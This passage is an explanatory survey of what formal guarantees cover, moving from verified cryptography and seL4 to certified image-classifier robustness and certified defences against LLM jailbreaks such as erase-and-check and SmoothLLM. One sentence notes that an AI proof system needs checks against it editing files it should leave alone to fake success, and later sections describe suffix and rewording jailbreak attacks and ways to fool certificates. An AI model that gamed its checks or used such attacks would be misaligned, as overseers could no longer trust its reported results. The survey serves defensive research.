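Apple publishes several limits of its proofs. They assume that the compiler is correct, although tests of CompCert's rivals suggest that compilers often are not. SAW could not cover every message length for ML-DSA, so Apple relied partly on tests. It also looked for information leaks with tests rather than proofs. Its engineers translated the official standards into Isabelle by hand, the step where Cryspen's specification went wrong.

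Such proofs are becoming much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a library in 11.4 hours, at a recorded cost of $466.99. People still specified what the main functions should do and supplied the trusted definitions and axioms. The proofs cover the portable version of the code, not the faster versions that use special processor instructions. The system also needs checks against false success, such as one that confirms the AI has not edited files it was supposed to leave alone. If proofs cost a few hundred dollars, errors in what people supply will probably account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

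### seL4's list of assumptions

The developers of seL4 show how to describe such limits. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart and controls what each can access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C follow its specification. Later proofs extended this to the machine code on some processors, which removes the need to trust the compiler. Other proofs showed that the kernel prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission.

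The project's website explains what these proofs assume:

| Subject | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Assembly code | A few hundred hand-written lines, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct |
| Hardware | The processor works as documented, and nobody has tampered with it |
| Caches and address translation | The kernel manages them correctly |
| Boot code | About 1,200 lines load the kernel properly and put it into a valid starting state |
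| Devices | No device that writes directly to memory overwrites the kernel |
| Information leaks | The hardware model includes every relevant channel |

The last assumption applies only to the proof that programs cannot read each other's data, and the project states that this assumption is false. The theorem covers leaks through memory and registers that the kernel controls, but not through timing. A customer can therefore rely on the theorem against a program that tries to obtain another's data through the kernel's functions, but not against one that measures how fast a shared cache responds, as in Spectre.

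Other items are things customers need to do. Someone who connects a network card, for example, has to verify its driver separately or use hardware that restricts which memory the card can reach.

The project has since worked on the timing gap. In 2019 Qian Ge and colleagues added "time protection" to an experimental version of seL4. This mechanism divides the caches between programs and clears other shared parts of the processor when switching between programs. It greatly reduced the leaks they measured, but some remained because software cannot clear parts of the processor that the manufacturer has provided no way to clear.

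## How a certified image classifier works and where its guarantee ends

The developers of seL4 proved that their kernel's code meets a written specification. Researchers can't do the same for an image classifier, because nobody can write a specification for recognising a dog in a photograph. They usually try to prove a smaller claim instead, that the label stays the same when the picture changes a little.

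An attacker can often make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer by altering an input slightly, in many cases too slightly for people to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have proposed many defences without proofs, and stronger attacks later defeated most of them.

Researchers need a way to measure small changes to an image before they can prove anything about them. A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The ℓ2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ0 norm is how many numbers changed. For example, adding 0.1 to four of the numbers is a change of size 0.2 in ℓ2, 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 4 in ℓ0. The certified radius is the size of the largest change for which a certificate holds.

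### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can turn any image classifier into one with certificates. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, has the original "base" classifier label them, and takes the most common label as the answer. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every colour value. It is much larger than the changes it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

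Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues used this method to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 labels. Their bound was loose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Label 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
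3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true share of the votes. The bound is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return the label and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The third step is necessary because nobody can exactly calculate the true share for a neural network. That step is also why the certificate can be wrong, here with a probability of at most 0.1%.

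### From a share of votes to a radius

Suppose the only labels are "dog" and "cat", and the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies "dog". An attacker changes the image by δ, which shifts every noisy copy by δ. The defender needs to know how far the share labelled "dog" can fall.

The proof makes no assumption about the base classifier, so it has to allow for the worst one that would produce the share p. Cohen and colleagues show that this classifier separates dogs from cats with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Only the position along that one direction then matters. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, because a share p of the noise has to fall short of it. After the attacker moves the image towards the boundary by a distance ‖δ‖,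 the remaining share of "dog" votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is above one half as long as the expression in the brackets is positive, so the label cannot change if

‖δ‖ < R, where R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. The defender would need roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes to establish p = 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. If p is 0.75, R falls to 0.34.

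With more than two labels, the radius also depends on an upper bound for the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues use 1 − p as this bound, which gives the same formula as with two labels.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) presents the result another way. If we convert the vote share with Φ⁻¹, the converted value changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. It starts at Φ⁻¹(p) and must reach 0 before the label can change, so the attacker must move the image a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p).

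R is the largest radius that can be proved from the vote share alone, because for any change longer than R, some base classifier would produce the same votes on the original image but a different label on the changed one.

### What the guarantee costs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Cohen and colleagues reported these results for ImageNet:

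| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise. A radius of 1.0 covers a change in one colour value from black to full brightness, or a change in 1,000 values by 8 steps each on the 255-step scale that digital images use.

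The number of votes also limits the radius. If all 100,000 votes agree, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true share is at least

0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

which gives a radius of about 3.8σ, or 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives the same label to every possible image and is therefore robust at any distance. Raising it is expensive. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

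In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Labelling it without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, far fewer than certification needs. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that the computing time and the remaining chance of a false certificate make smoothing unsuitable where a guarantee must be absolute, and proposes networks with deterministic certificates instead. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying nearly ten times faster, but it relies on a locally linear approximation of the model, whereas Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no assumption about the model.

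The guarantee also doesn't cover abstentions. An attacker who stays within the radius cannot change the winning label, but may be able to make the vote so close that the system returns no label.

### Following intervals through the network

Interval bound propagation, which needs no noise or votes, replaces each colour value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε, where ε is a budget the defender chooses. It then calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit of the network could take. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The image gets a certificate if the winning label's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other label.

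This certificate is deterministic and uses the ℓ∞ norm. The method overestimates ranges because it treats every interval as independent. For example, it calculates that a − a lies between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. These overestimates grow from layer to layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the bounds can be quite weak for networks in general but become tight if developers train the network with them in mind. They achieved the best results of the time on several small-image datasets, but had to use downscaled images for ImageNet.

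### A different measure of change

A certificate in one norm gives only limited protection against an attacker who works in another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a critical paper on certified robustness, give a formula for the conversion. For an image with d colour values, a certificate with radius r in the ℓp norm covers changes in the ℓq norm up to

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) · r

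Dividing an ℓ2 radius by the square root of d, the number of colour values in the image, gives the ℓ∞ radius it guarantees. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees protection against changes of only about 0.0013, or 0.33/255, per colour value if every value may change.

The smallest possible change to a stored colour value is 1/255. An attacker who changes every value by that amount makes a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.52, which this certificate does not cover. In Cohen and colleagues' results for ImageNet, certified accuracy at that distance would be between 19% and 37%. The certificate does cover changes of 1/255 to any 16,000 or so of the values, about 11% of the image.

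The reverse conversion can give an equally weak guarantee. An ℓ∞ certificate for 2/255 holds if every colour value changes by two steps, but not if a single value changes by three.

The loss is less serious than the formula suggests, for two reasons. First, larger pictures stay recognisable under more noise, so a defender can use a larger σ and obtain a larger radius. Second, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting the ℓ2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing can give state-of-the-art results for ℓ∞. Researchers have also developed certificates for other measures, such as edit distance for text.

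### Valid certificates for wrong labels

Norms are a poor measure of what people notice. A gentle change in lighting across a photograph alters thousands of colour values, so the ℓ2 distance is large, but the picture still looks normal.

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used changes of this kind to search for natural-looking pictures that received both a wrong label and a certificate with a large radius. In one case, the original photograph had a certified radius of 0.13, while the altered and mislabelled version had 0.24. The table compares average radii under randomized smoothing. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures with ten labels.

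| Images | σ | Mean radius, original images | Mean radius, altered images with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels had larger radii than the right ones. The ImageNet results were weaker, and at the two higher noise levels the altered pictures had clearly smaller radii. To save computing time, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

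They found the same problem with a method based on interval bound propagation. With a budget of 2/255, the larger CIFAR-10 models correctly labelled and certified 46% of the original images on average, and gave certificates for wrong labels to 50% of the altered ones. With 8/255, the figures were 29% and 33%. (The paper's text mentions only about 15% for the smaller budget, which does not match its own table.)

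All these certificates are valid, apart from the small error rate of smoothing. No picture within the certified radius of the altered one has a different label. The original picture is outside that radius, so the certificate does not cover it. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that a certificate is not always a good indicator of robustness or accuracy. A company that let certified images skip further checks would be less protected than the theorem seems to imply.

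### Rounding errors

The proofs use real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round most results to a fixed number of digits. Verified software has the same kind of gap between proof and program.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested a verifier that is supposed to give an exact answer for each image. They ran the same trained networks with five standard implementations of one operation, on 32 test images from each of two collections. They started from versions of these images with altered brightness that lay very close to the limit of what the verifier would accept. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had ruled out. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation, ranging from 1 in 32 to 25 in 32. A certificate of this kind therefore applies to a particular implementation as well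 as to a model.

In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) started from unaltered images and judged success by two standards, because rounding also affects the computed distance between two images. The weak standard required the distance computed in ordinary computer arithmetic to be within the certified radius, while the strong standard required the true distance to be within it.

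| Classifier and certificate | Weak standard | Strong standard |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers, exact formula | About 50% | About 5% |
| Linear classifiers for handwritten digits, exact formula | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Small neural network, conservative verifier | 2.6% | Not tested |
| Ordinarily trained neural network, verifier based on integer programming | 15.83% | Not tested |

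If the certificates were sound, every figure would be zero. But the violations usually lie extremely close to the certified radius, in one example differing from it only in the 13th decimal place. An attacker gains almost nothing from them, since a slightly larger change would often have worked anyway. Jin and colleagues also reported a success rate of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing. This figure is doubtful because Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce it. They suspected that some of the successes were due to chance in the random vote.

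Voráček and Hein found a much larger error in smoothing. They built a classifier for which the standard procedure certified a radius of 3 around each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The proof relies on noisy copies of two similar images being hard to tell apart. But on a computer, the last digits of a noisy copy can reveal which image the noise was added to, and a classifier can use them. These digits act as a side channel, much like the time a decryption takes.

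Such a classifier would have to be built deliberately. Voráček and Hein imagine a dishonest company building one to pass an official robustness test, and they compare this with the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected the emissions test. For ordinary classifiers, they found no substantial difference between the standard certificates and sound ones.

Their repair rounds the noisy images to a fixed grid and draws them directly from the correct distribution with exact arithmetic. It increased the time per CIFAR-10 image only from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, so there is little reason not to use it. For other certificates, Jin and colleagues propose calculating with intervals guaranteed to contain the true value. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius is not enough in general, because the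 rounding error depends on the model and the data and can be large.

Rounding is the easiest of these problems to fix. Sound methods already exist, at least for smoothing and simple models, and they restore the guarantee the proof was meant to give. Large networks on specialised hardware are harder, since a verifier would have to account for exactly how the hardware calculates.

### Certificates that help an attacker

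An attacker can use a certificate to rule out changes to an image that cannot succeed. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared an attack that uses the target model's certificates with established attacks that ignore them. They report that the certificate-based attack produced adversarial examples with minimal changes 74% more often than comparable attacks, and that the median change was more than 10% smaller.

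The attack's median change was 11% smaller for handwritten digits, 12% smaller for CIFAR-10 and 52% smaller for ImageNet. However, the attack succeeded less often on ImageNet than on the other two, and one older method had a noticeably higher success rate there. An attacker therefore benefits mainly from making a smaller change, which is harder to detect, and not necessarily from succeeding on more images.

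None of this contradicts the certificates, because all the adversarial examples lie outside the certified radius. But Cullen and colleagues conclude that defenders should treat certificates and vote shares as highly confidential. This would be an odd rule in cryptography, where a proof normally has to hold even if the attacker knows everything about the system except the secret key. Secrecy also helps only if the attacker has no copy of the model, since anyone with a copy can compute the certificates. If the model is private, the defender loses little by returning the label without the radius.

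### A stable label can be wrong

The spoofed certificates are an example of a more general limit. The 2025 paper by Cullen and colleagues states as a theorem that a certificate can belong to a right or a wrong label, so its existence does not show whether someone has tampered with the image. They give the example of a useless classifier that assigns every image the same label with a vote share of 0.75. It still certifies every image, with a radius of 0.34 if σ is 0.5.

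Researchers can easily overlook this because they work with test images whose correct labels they know, and certified accuracy counts only images that the classifier labels correctly. Once the classifier is in use, nobody has the correct label to compare with its output, and only the radius is available.

The certificate is still useful if the defender knows how much the attacker can change an image. Suppose the attacker can change it by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 1. The classifier must then give the original image the same label, though that label may be wrong.

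A certified classifier can be wrong because its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) made small changes to images that led people to label them differently. Certified models provably kept the old labels because the changes were within the certified radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples make models more vulnerable to this opposite kind. A larger certified radius is therefore not always better, because it can include images whose correct label is different.

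### The case for certifying anyway

Much of this criticism comes from a group at the University of Melbourne, including the work by Jin and colleagues and both papers led by Andrew Cullen. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They admit that practitioners have not widely adopted certified defences. They also acknowledge that critics have called the usual threat model too weak, because real attackers need not stay within a norm bound, and too strong, because it assumes that attackers can change every part of the input.

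They mainly argue that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement. Someone who can make large changes that people overlook can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails on small changes is insecure against both. They add that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person", so researchers are left with norms, which they can prove things about. These arguments answer the problem of different norms well and partly answer Ghiasi and colleagues. They justify the research, but they don't make the certificate on a spoofed image any more useful.

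Mangal and colleagues also argue that certification ends the cycle of broken and repaired defences. That is true within the certified radius, where no future attack can succeed if the certificate is sound. They describe systems that check each image as it arrives and abstain if they cannot certify it. Such a check would stop many simple attacks, but a spoofed image would pass it.

They disagree more directly with Tramèr and colleagues about whether robustness has to reduce accuracy. Mangal and colleagues argue that in theory it does not, provided that images with different labels are far enough apart. The pictures made by Tramèr and colleagues don't meet that condition, at least at the radii those models certified. Mangal and colleagues could reply that such pictures hardly ever occur naturally. But an attacker can still make them, so the safest conclusion is that the radius should stay below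 the distance at which people would label the image differently.

Cullen and colleagues (2025) discuss two objections to their position. The first is that even an incomplete improvement helps security. They accept this but fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protection. The objection is convincing for the limits on norms and unnoticed changes, because partial protection still helps. It is less convincing for published certificates, which can make a model easier to attack.

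The second objection is that certificates are still a research tool for experts, who understand what a certificate means, and that researchers are not responsible for other people's expectations. Cullen and colleagues reply that the results will reach people who do not know the details. The advertising for confidential computing supports their reply, since it could mislead buyers even though the makers had published the technology's limits.

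## Certificates against text jailbreaks

An attacker who alters a photograph usually wants the change to go unnoticed, but someone attacking a chatbot doesn't need to hide changes and can add any amount of strange text to a message. Researchers therefore rarely try to prove that a model cannot be jailbroken. They usually prove that if a safety filter classifies a request as harmful, it will still do so after a limited number of edits, counted in characters or tokens (the words and parts of words that language models process).

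Such a certificate doesn't cover the model's answer or harmful requests that the filter misses even before an attacker alters them. Nobody certifies that the filter will still pass an altered harmless request, since an attacker has little reason to get one refused.

### Checking every shortened version

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, the first certified defence of this kind. It deals with attackers who add text to a harmful request without changing the request itself. The simplest case is the suffix attack, which adds text only at the end. The method works as follows against suffixes of up to d tokens.

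1. Run the safety filter on the whole input.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter on the rest, then delete the last two, and so on up to d tokens.
3. Label the input harmful if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added at most d tokens, one of the shortened versions that erase-and-check tests is exactly the original request. So if the filter flags the original, erase-and-check flags the attacked input too. This proof holds however the attacker found the suffix, and the defender needs no noise or votes.

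This also makes certified accuracy easy to measure, because the defender only has to run the filter on unmodified harmful requests. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, it flagged 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier that Kumar and colleagues trained for the purpose, recognised all 120 of its test requests. These figures apply to every value of d, because a longer suffix only means more checks.

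A filter that flagged every input would have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the rate of false alarms. With d = 20, the two filters correctly passed 97% and 98% of safe requests.

The cost depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For an input of 100 tokens, including the attacker's, the defender has to check this many versions:

| What the attacker can add | Versions to check |
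|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 separate tokens, anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

The third figure is the number of ways to delete zero, one, two or three tokens out of 100, or 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with the small classifier, checking a request took 0.3 seconds on average when the attacker could add one block of up to 30 tokens. When the attacker could add separate tokens instead, it took 4.59 seconds for up to four tokens and 28.11 seconds for up to six.

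Checking more versions of a request also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each check independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of raising one, 166,751 checks would flag 81% of safe requests. Real checks are not independent, because the versions resemble each other, and a filter can be trained to handle them. The small classifier, which was trained on shortened safe requests, wrongly flagged only 1 of 120 safe requests even with up to six deletions. The Llama 2 filter had no such training and got worse as the number of versions grew.

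Kumar and colleagues also tried variants that need less computation. One checks a random 30% of the shortened versions and caught more than 90% of the suffix attacks in their tests. But it has no certificate, because it may skip the version that removes exactly the attack suffix.

Erase-and-check has the most convincing proof of any method here, but the proof covers only attackers who add text to a harmful request. If an attacker rewords the request, deleting words cannot recover the original. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

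### Noise and a majority vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) designed *SmoothLLM* to protect the model that answers rather than a separate filter. They had noticed that automatically generated suffixes are fragile. The best-known suffix attack succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, both open models, but changing 10% of the suffix's characters could bring these rates below 1%.

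SmoothLLM makes N copies of the input and changes a share q of the characters in each, chosen at random. The model answers every copy, and a judge, usually another program, decides which answers are harmful. The system then takes a majority vote and returns one of the answers in the majority.

This looks like the randomized smoothing used for images, but the guarantee is of a different kind. For an image, the defender counts the votes on the actual input and assumes nothing about the attack. Robey and colleagues instead assume that the attack has a particular weakness. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least k of its characters change, and works whenever fewer do. Let α be the probability that at least k characters of the suffix change in one noisy copy. The defence then succeeds with probability

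Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance that at least half the copies defeat the attack. Voting strengthens whichever side is ahead. With ten copies, α = 0.8 gives a success probability of 99.4%, while α = 0.3 gives only 15%.

The defence's probability of success therefore depends heavily on k. In Robey and colleagues' data for Llama 2, the average attacked input had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. With 10% noise, SmoothLLM changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. For ten copies, the formula gives the defence a success probability of about 99% if k is 8 and less than 0.1% if k is 12. SmoothLLM does not measure k for each incoming input.

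Robey and colleagues call the assumption "simplifying" and use the formula mainly to choose N and q. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the proof with the same assumption. Describing the result as a certificate without mentioning k is misleading, because the theorem covers only attacks that are easy to break.

SmoothLLM's measured results were good for the time. With enough copies, it reduced the suffix attack's success rate to below 1% on both models. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it also halved the success rate of an attack that rewords requests, although the theorem doesn't apply to that attack. The noise made the models somewhat worse at ordinary tasks. On a set of common-sense questions, Vicuna's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 71.9% at a noise level of 5%.

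In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited several defences on six newer open models. They found that the conditions SmoothLLM and erase-and-check rely on do not hold for fluent, reworded requests.

### A guarantee fitted to known attacks

The k-unstable assumption makes a prediction that researchers can test. If it is true, the success rate of an attack should drop to zero once enough characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that the rate falls gradually and levels off above zero. For the suffix attack on Llama 2, they fitted two curves, where k is the number of changed characters:

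success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, if the changes are scattered

success rate ≈ 0.165·e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, if the changes form one block

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. Once at least k characters of the suffix change, the attack may still succeed, but with a probability of at most ε. The chance that one noisy copy defeats the attack is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε)·Pr[at least k suffix characters change]

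and the voting formula stays the same. (They also correct a slip in the original paper, whose printed formula for α counts the ways to choose characters from the wrong set.)

In their worked example, an organisation wants the defence to succeed 95% of the time and accepts ε = 0.05. The curve for scattered changes falls below 5% at k = 6, and they find that ten copies are then typically enough.

Fitting ε to data is more honest than making an assumption the data contradict, but it gives a weaker guarantee than a worst-case one. An erase-and-check certificate for 20 tokens will still hold for suffix attacks invented next year, whereas the fitted ε describes attacks that already existed when Kumarappan and Mehrotra ran their tests. They assume an attacker who does not adapt to the defence, and note that the rewording attack would need a larger k for the same ε. Goldreich's argument for security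 proofs applies here, since a real attacker chooses the attack after the defender has finished the design.

Another problem is that the fitted curve gives an average over many attacks, but the voting formula treats ε as an independent chance of success for each noisy copy of one attack. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the other 95% never do. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts that a vote over ten copies will almost always block the attack. But the defence fails against every durable suffix, because all ten copies vote the same way. An attacker who finds one such suffix may be able to keep using it.

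The first curve never falls below 1.3%, so an organisation that wanted ε = 0.01 could not find a suitable k. Kumarappan and Mehrotra list several limits, including that the curves may not carry over to other attacks or to models larger than the two they tested. Their number is best read as an estimate of how the defence performs against attacks like those in the sample.

### Repairing the noisy copies

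Randomly changing characters can disrupt an attacker's suffix, but it also makes the message harder for the model to understand. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair step to address this. The system damages each copy of the message by changing characters or words, then repairs it by correcting the spelling, paraphrasing, summarising or translating it. The model answers the repaired copies, and the system takes a vote.

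The word "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting. Let α be the probability that the model refuses one repaired copy of an attacked request. The whole system then refuses with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For N = 10 and ε = 0.05, α must be at least 0.89. The exact formula in SmoothLLM gives the same 95% guarantee for an α of only about 0.70, so the bound is not tight, although the paper says it is. For N = 2, which the paper recommends when speed matters, the theorem cannot guarantee more than a 63% chance of refusal, because a higher figure would require α to be greater than 1.

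More importantly, the theorem does not tell anyone what α is for a new attack. To connect it to the amount of noise q, Lin and colleagues assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + L·q

and call L a Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant, however, limits how fast a quantity can change, while their argument needs refusals to grow at some minimum rate. They don't prove that this happens for every attack, and an attacker would look for one where it doesn't. The paper gives no certified radius, so there is no set of edits that the guarantee covers.

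The tests are more informative than the theorem. This table gives the success rates of several types of attack on Vicuna and the share of ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Defence | Suffix attack | Rewording | Mixed strategies | Rewording adapted to the defence | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | Not applicable | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |
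| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, best version | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |

The new method does little harm to ordinary use and probably offers the best compromise of the three defences, but it still let through more than a third of the attacks with mixed strategies. Erase-and-check stopped slightly more attacks but halved the share of instructions followed, a much larger loss than the 2 or 3% of false alarms that Kumar and colleagues reported. The harm to ordinary use evidently depends a lot on the filter and on the requests tested.

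Erase-and-check did well against rewording, an attack its certificate does not cover. SmoothLLM did much worse against the same attack. So a defence can be useful against attacks outside its guarantee, but only tests can show how useful.

### The knapsack bound

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025, since revised), Chen, Wei and colleagues make no assumption about how an attack behaves. They return to certifying a safety filter, here a language model instructed to label requests safe or unsafe. Their system makes many noisy copies of a request, changing each token with probability β by either hiding it or replacing it with a random one. Another model tidies up each copy before the filter judges it. The system flags the request if the share of copies labelled unsafe reaches a threshold τ.

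Suppose the filter flags a share p of the noisy copies of a harmful request, and an attacker then replaces d of the request's tokens. Chen and colleagues work out how far the share can fall by looking for the worst filter that would produce p, as Cohen and colleagues did for images.

They treat this as a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with items that each have a weight and a value. Each possible noisy text is an item. Its weight is the probability that it arises from the original request, and its value is the probability that it arises from the altered one. The worst filter flags texts with a total weight of p and the smallest possible total value. To find it, we sort the texts by value divided by weight and take them from the lowest ratio up until their weights add up to p. Their total value is the lowest alarm rate that the attacker could cause.

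If the noise only hides tokens, there are just two groups of texts:

- In some texts at least one of the d original tokens is still visible. Such a text cannot arise from the altered request, so its value is zero. Together these texts have weight 1 − βᵈ.
- In the others all d tokens are hidden. Such a text is equally likely to arise from either request, so its value equals its weight. Together these texts have weight βᵈ.

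The worst filter uses up the first group before it touches the second, and the share of alarms on the altered request is therefore at least

p − (1 − βᵈ)

For example, if β = 0.1 and a filter flags 99.5% of the noisy copies, the formula guarantees only that it will flag at least 0.5% of them after two edits. As with images, no better guarantee is possible from p alone.

A majority vote would not raise the alarm if the filter flagged only 0.5% of the copies, so Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 copy in 22,000. They chose this value by testing ordinary requests, but they don't claim to have established the false-alarm rate in general use.

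With this threshold, they certified 50 requests from AdvBench, using a million noisy copies of each and 99% confidence per request. With GPT-4o as the filter and random replacement as the noise, the average certified radius for edits anywhere was 2.02 tokens. The radius depends heavily on the threshold. The next table shows averages over three filters, including GPT-4o.

| Alarm threshold τ | Mean radius, hidden tokens | Mean radius, replaced tokens |
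|---|---|---|
| 0.000046 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.001 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The formula explains the last row for hidden tokens. With β = 0.1, certifying even one edit would require p to be exactly 1, which no number of samples can establish.

The low threshold also means the defence takes a lot of computation to run. An altered request at the edge of the certificate might set off the filter in only 1 of 22,000 copies, so the system would need about 100,000 copies of every incoming message to have a 99% chance of at least one alarm. Certification was also slow, and the full set of experiments took roughly two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

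For short requests, a radius of about two tokens may be close to the most anyone should want. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens someone would have to remove from each request before it stopped being harmful, which put the largest sensible radius at 2.12 on average. A larger one would include requests that have become harmless, the same problem Tramèr and colleagues found with images. Longer requests leave more room for improvement. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the sensible limit rose to 14.6, but the best average radius they reported for Llama 3 was only 6.84.

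They also report an average radius of 6.41 for suffixes, with a Llama 3 filter and β = 0.25. This does not guarantee protection against every six-token suffix added to every request. They define the region the attacker can change as follows:

1. The first ten tokens of the request are fixed, and receive no noise.
2. The system adds 20 repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request.
3. The attacker can replace tokens anywhere after the first ten, in the padding or in the rest of the request, and the noise applies to this whole region.

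Chen and colleagues include the rest of the request because a defender cannot tell where an attacker's suffix begins. They state that the radius, which counts replaced tokens in this region, does not certify the length of an arbitrary suffix. The suffixes in their attack tests were 20 tokens long, well beyond the radius.

The figure also reflects the settings more than the filter. With hidden tokens, β = 0.25 and the same threshold, the formula allows a radius of at most 7, and the measured average was 6.57. Raising β to 0.5 increases the limit to 14 and the average to 12.35. If β is 1, the noise destroys everything after the tenth token. The radius is then infinite because the filter judges only the first ten tokens, so it would ignore a suffix that changed the request's meaning.

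For suffixes alone, erase-and-check gives a stronger guarantee with a fraction of the computation. Unlike erase-and-check, the knapsack bound also covers changes to the request itself, but it covers only replacements. An inserted token shifts every later token by one place, so a single insertion can count as dozens of replacements. Chen and colleagues state that their certificates do not cover insertions, deletions or the safety of a complete chatbot, and they recommend using them alongside other protection.

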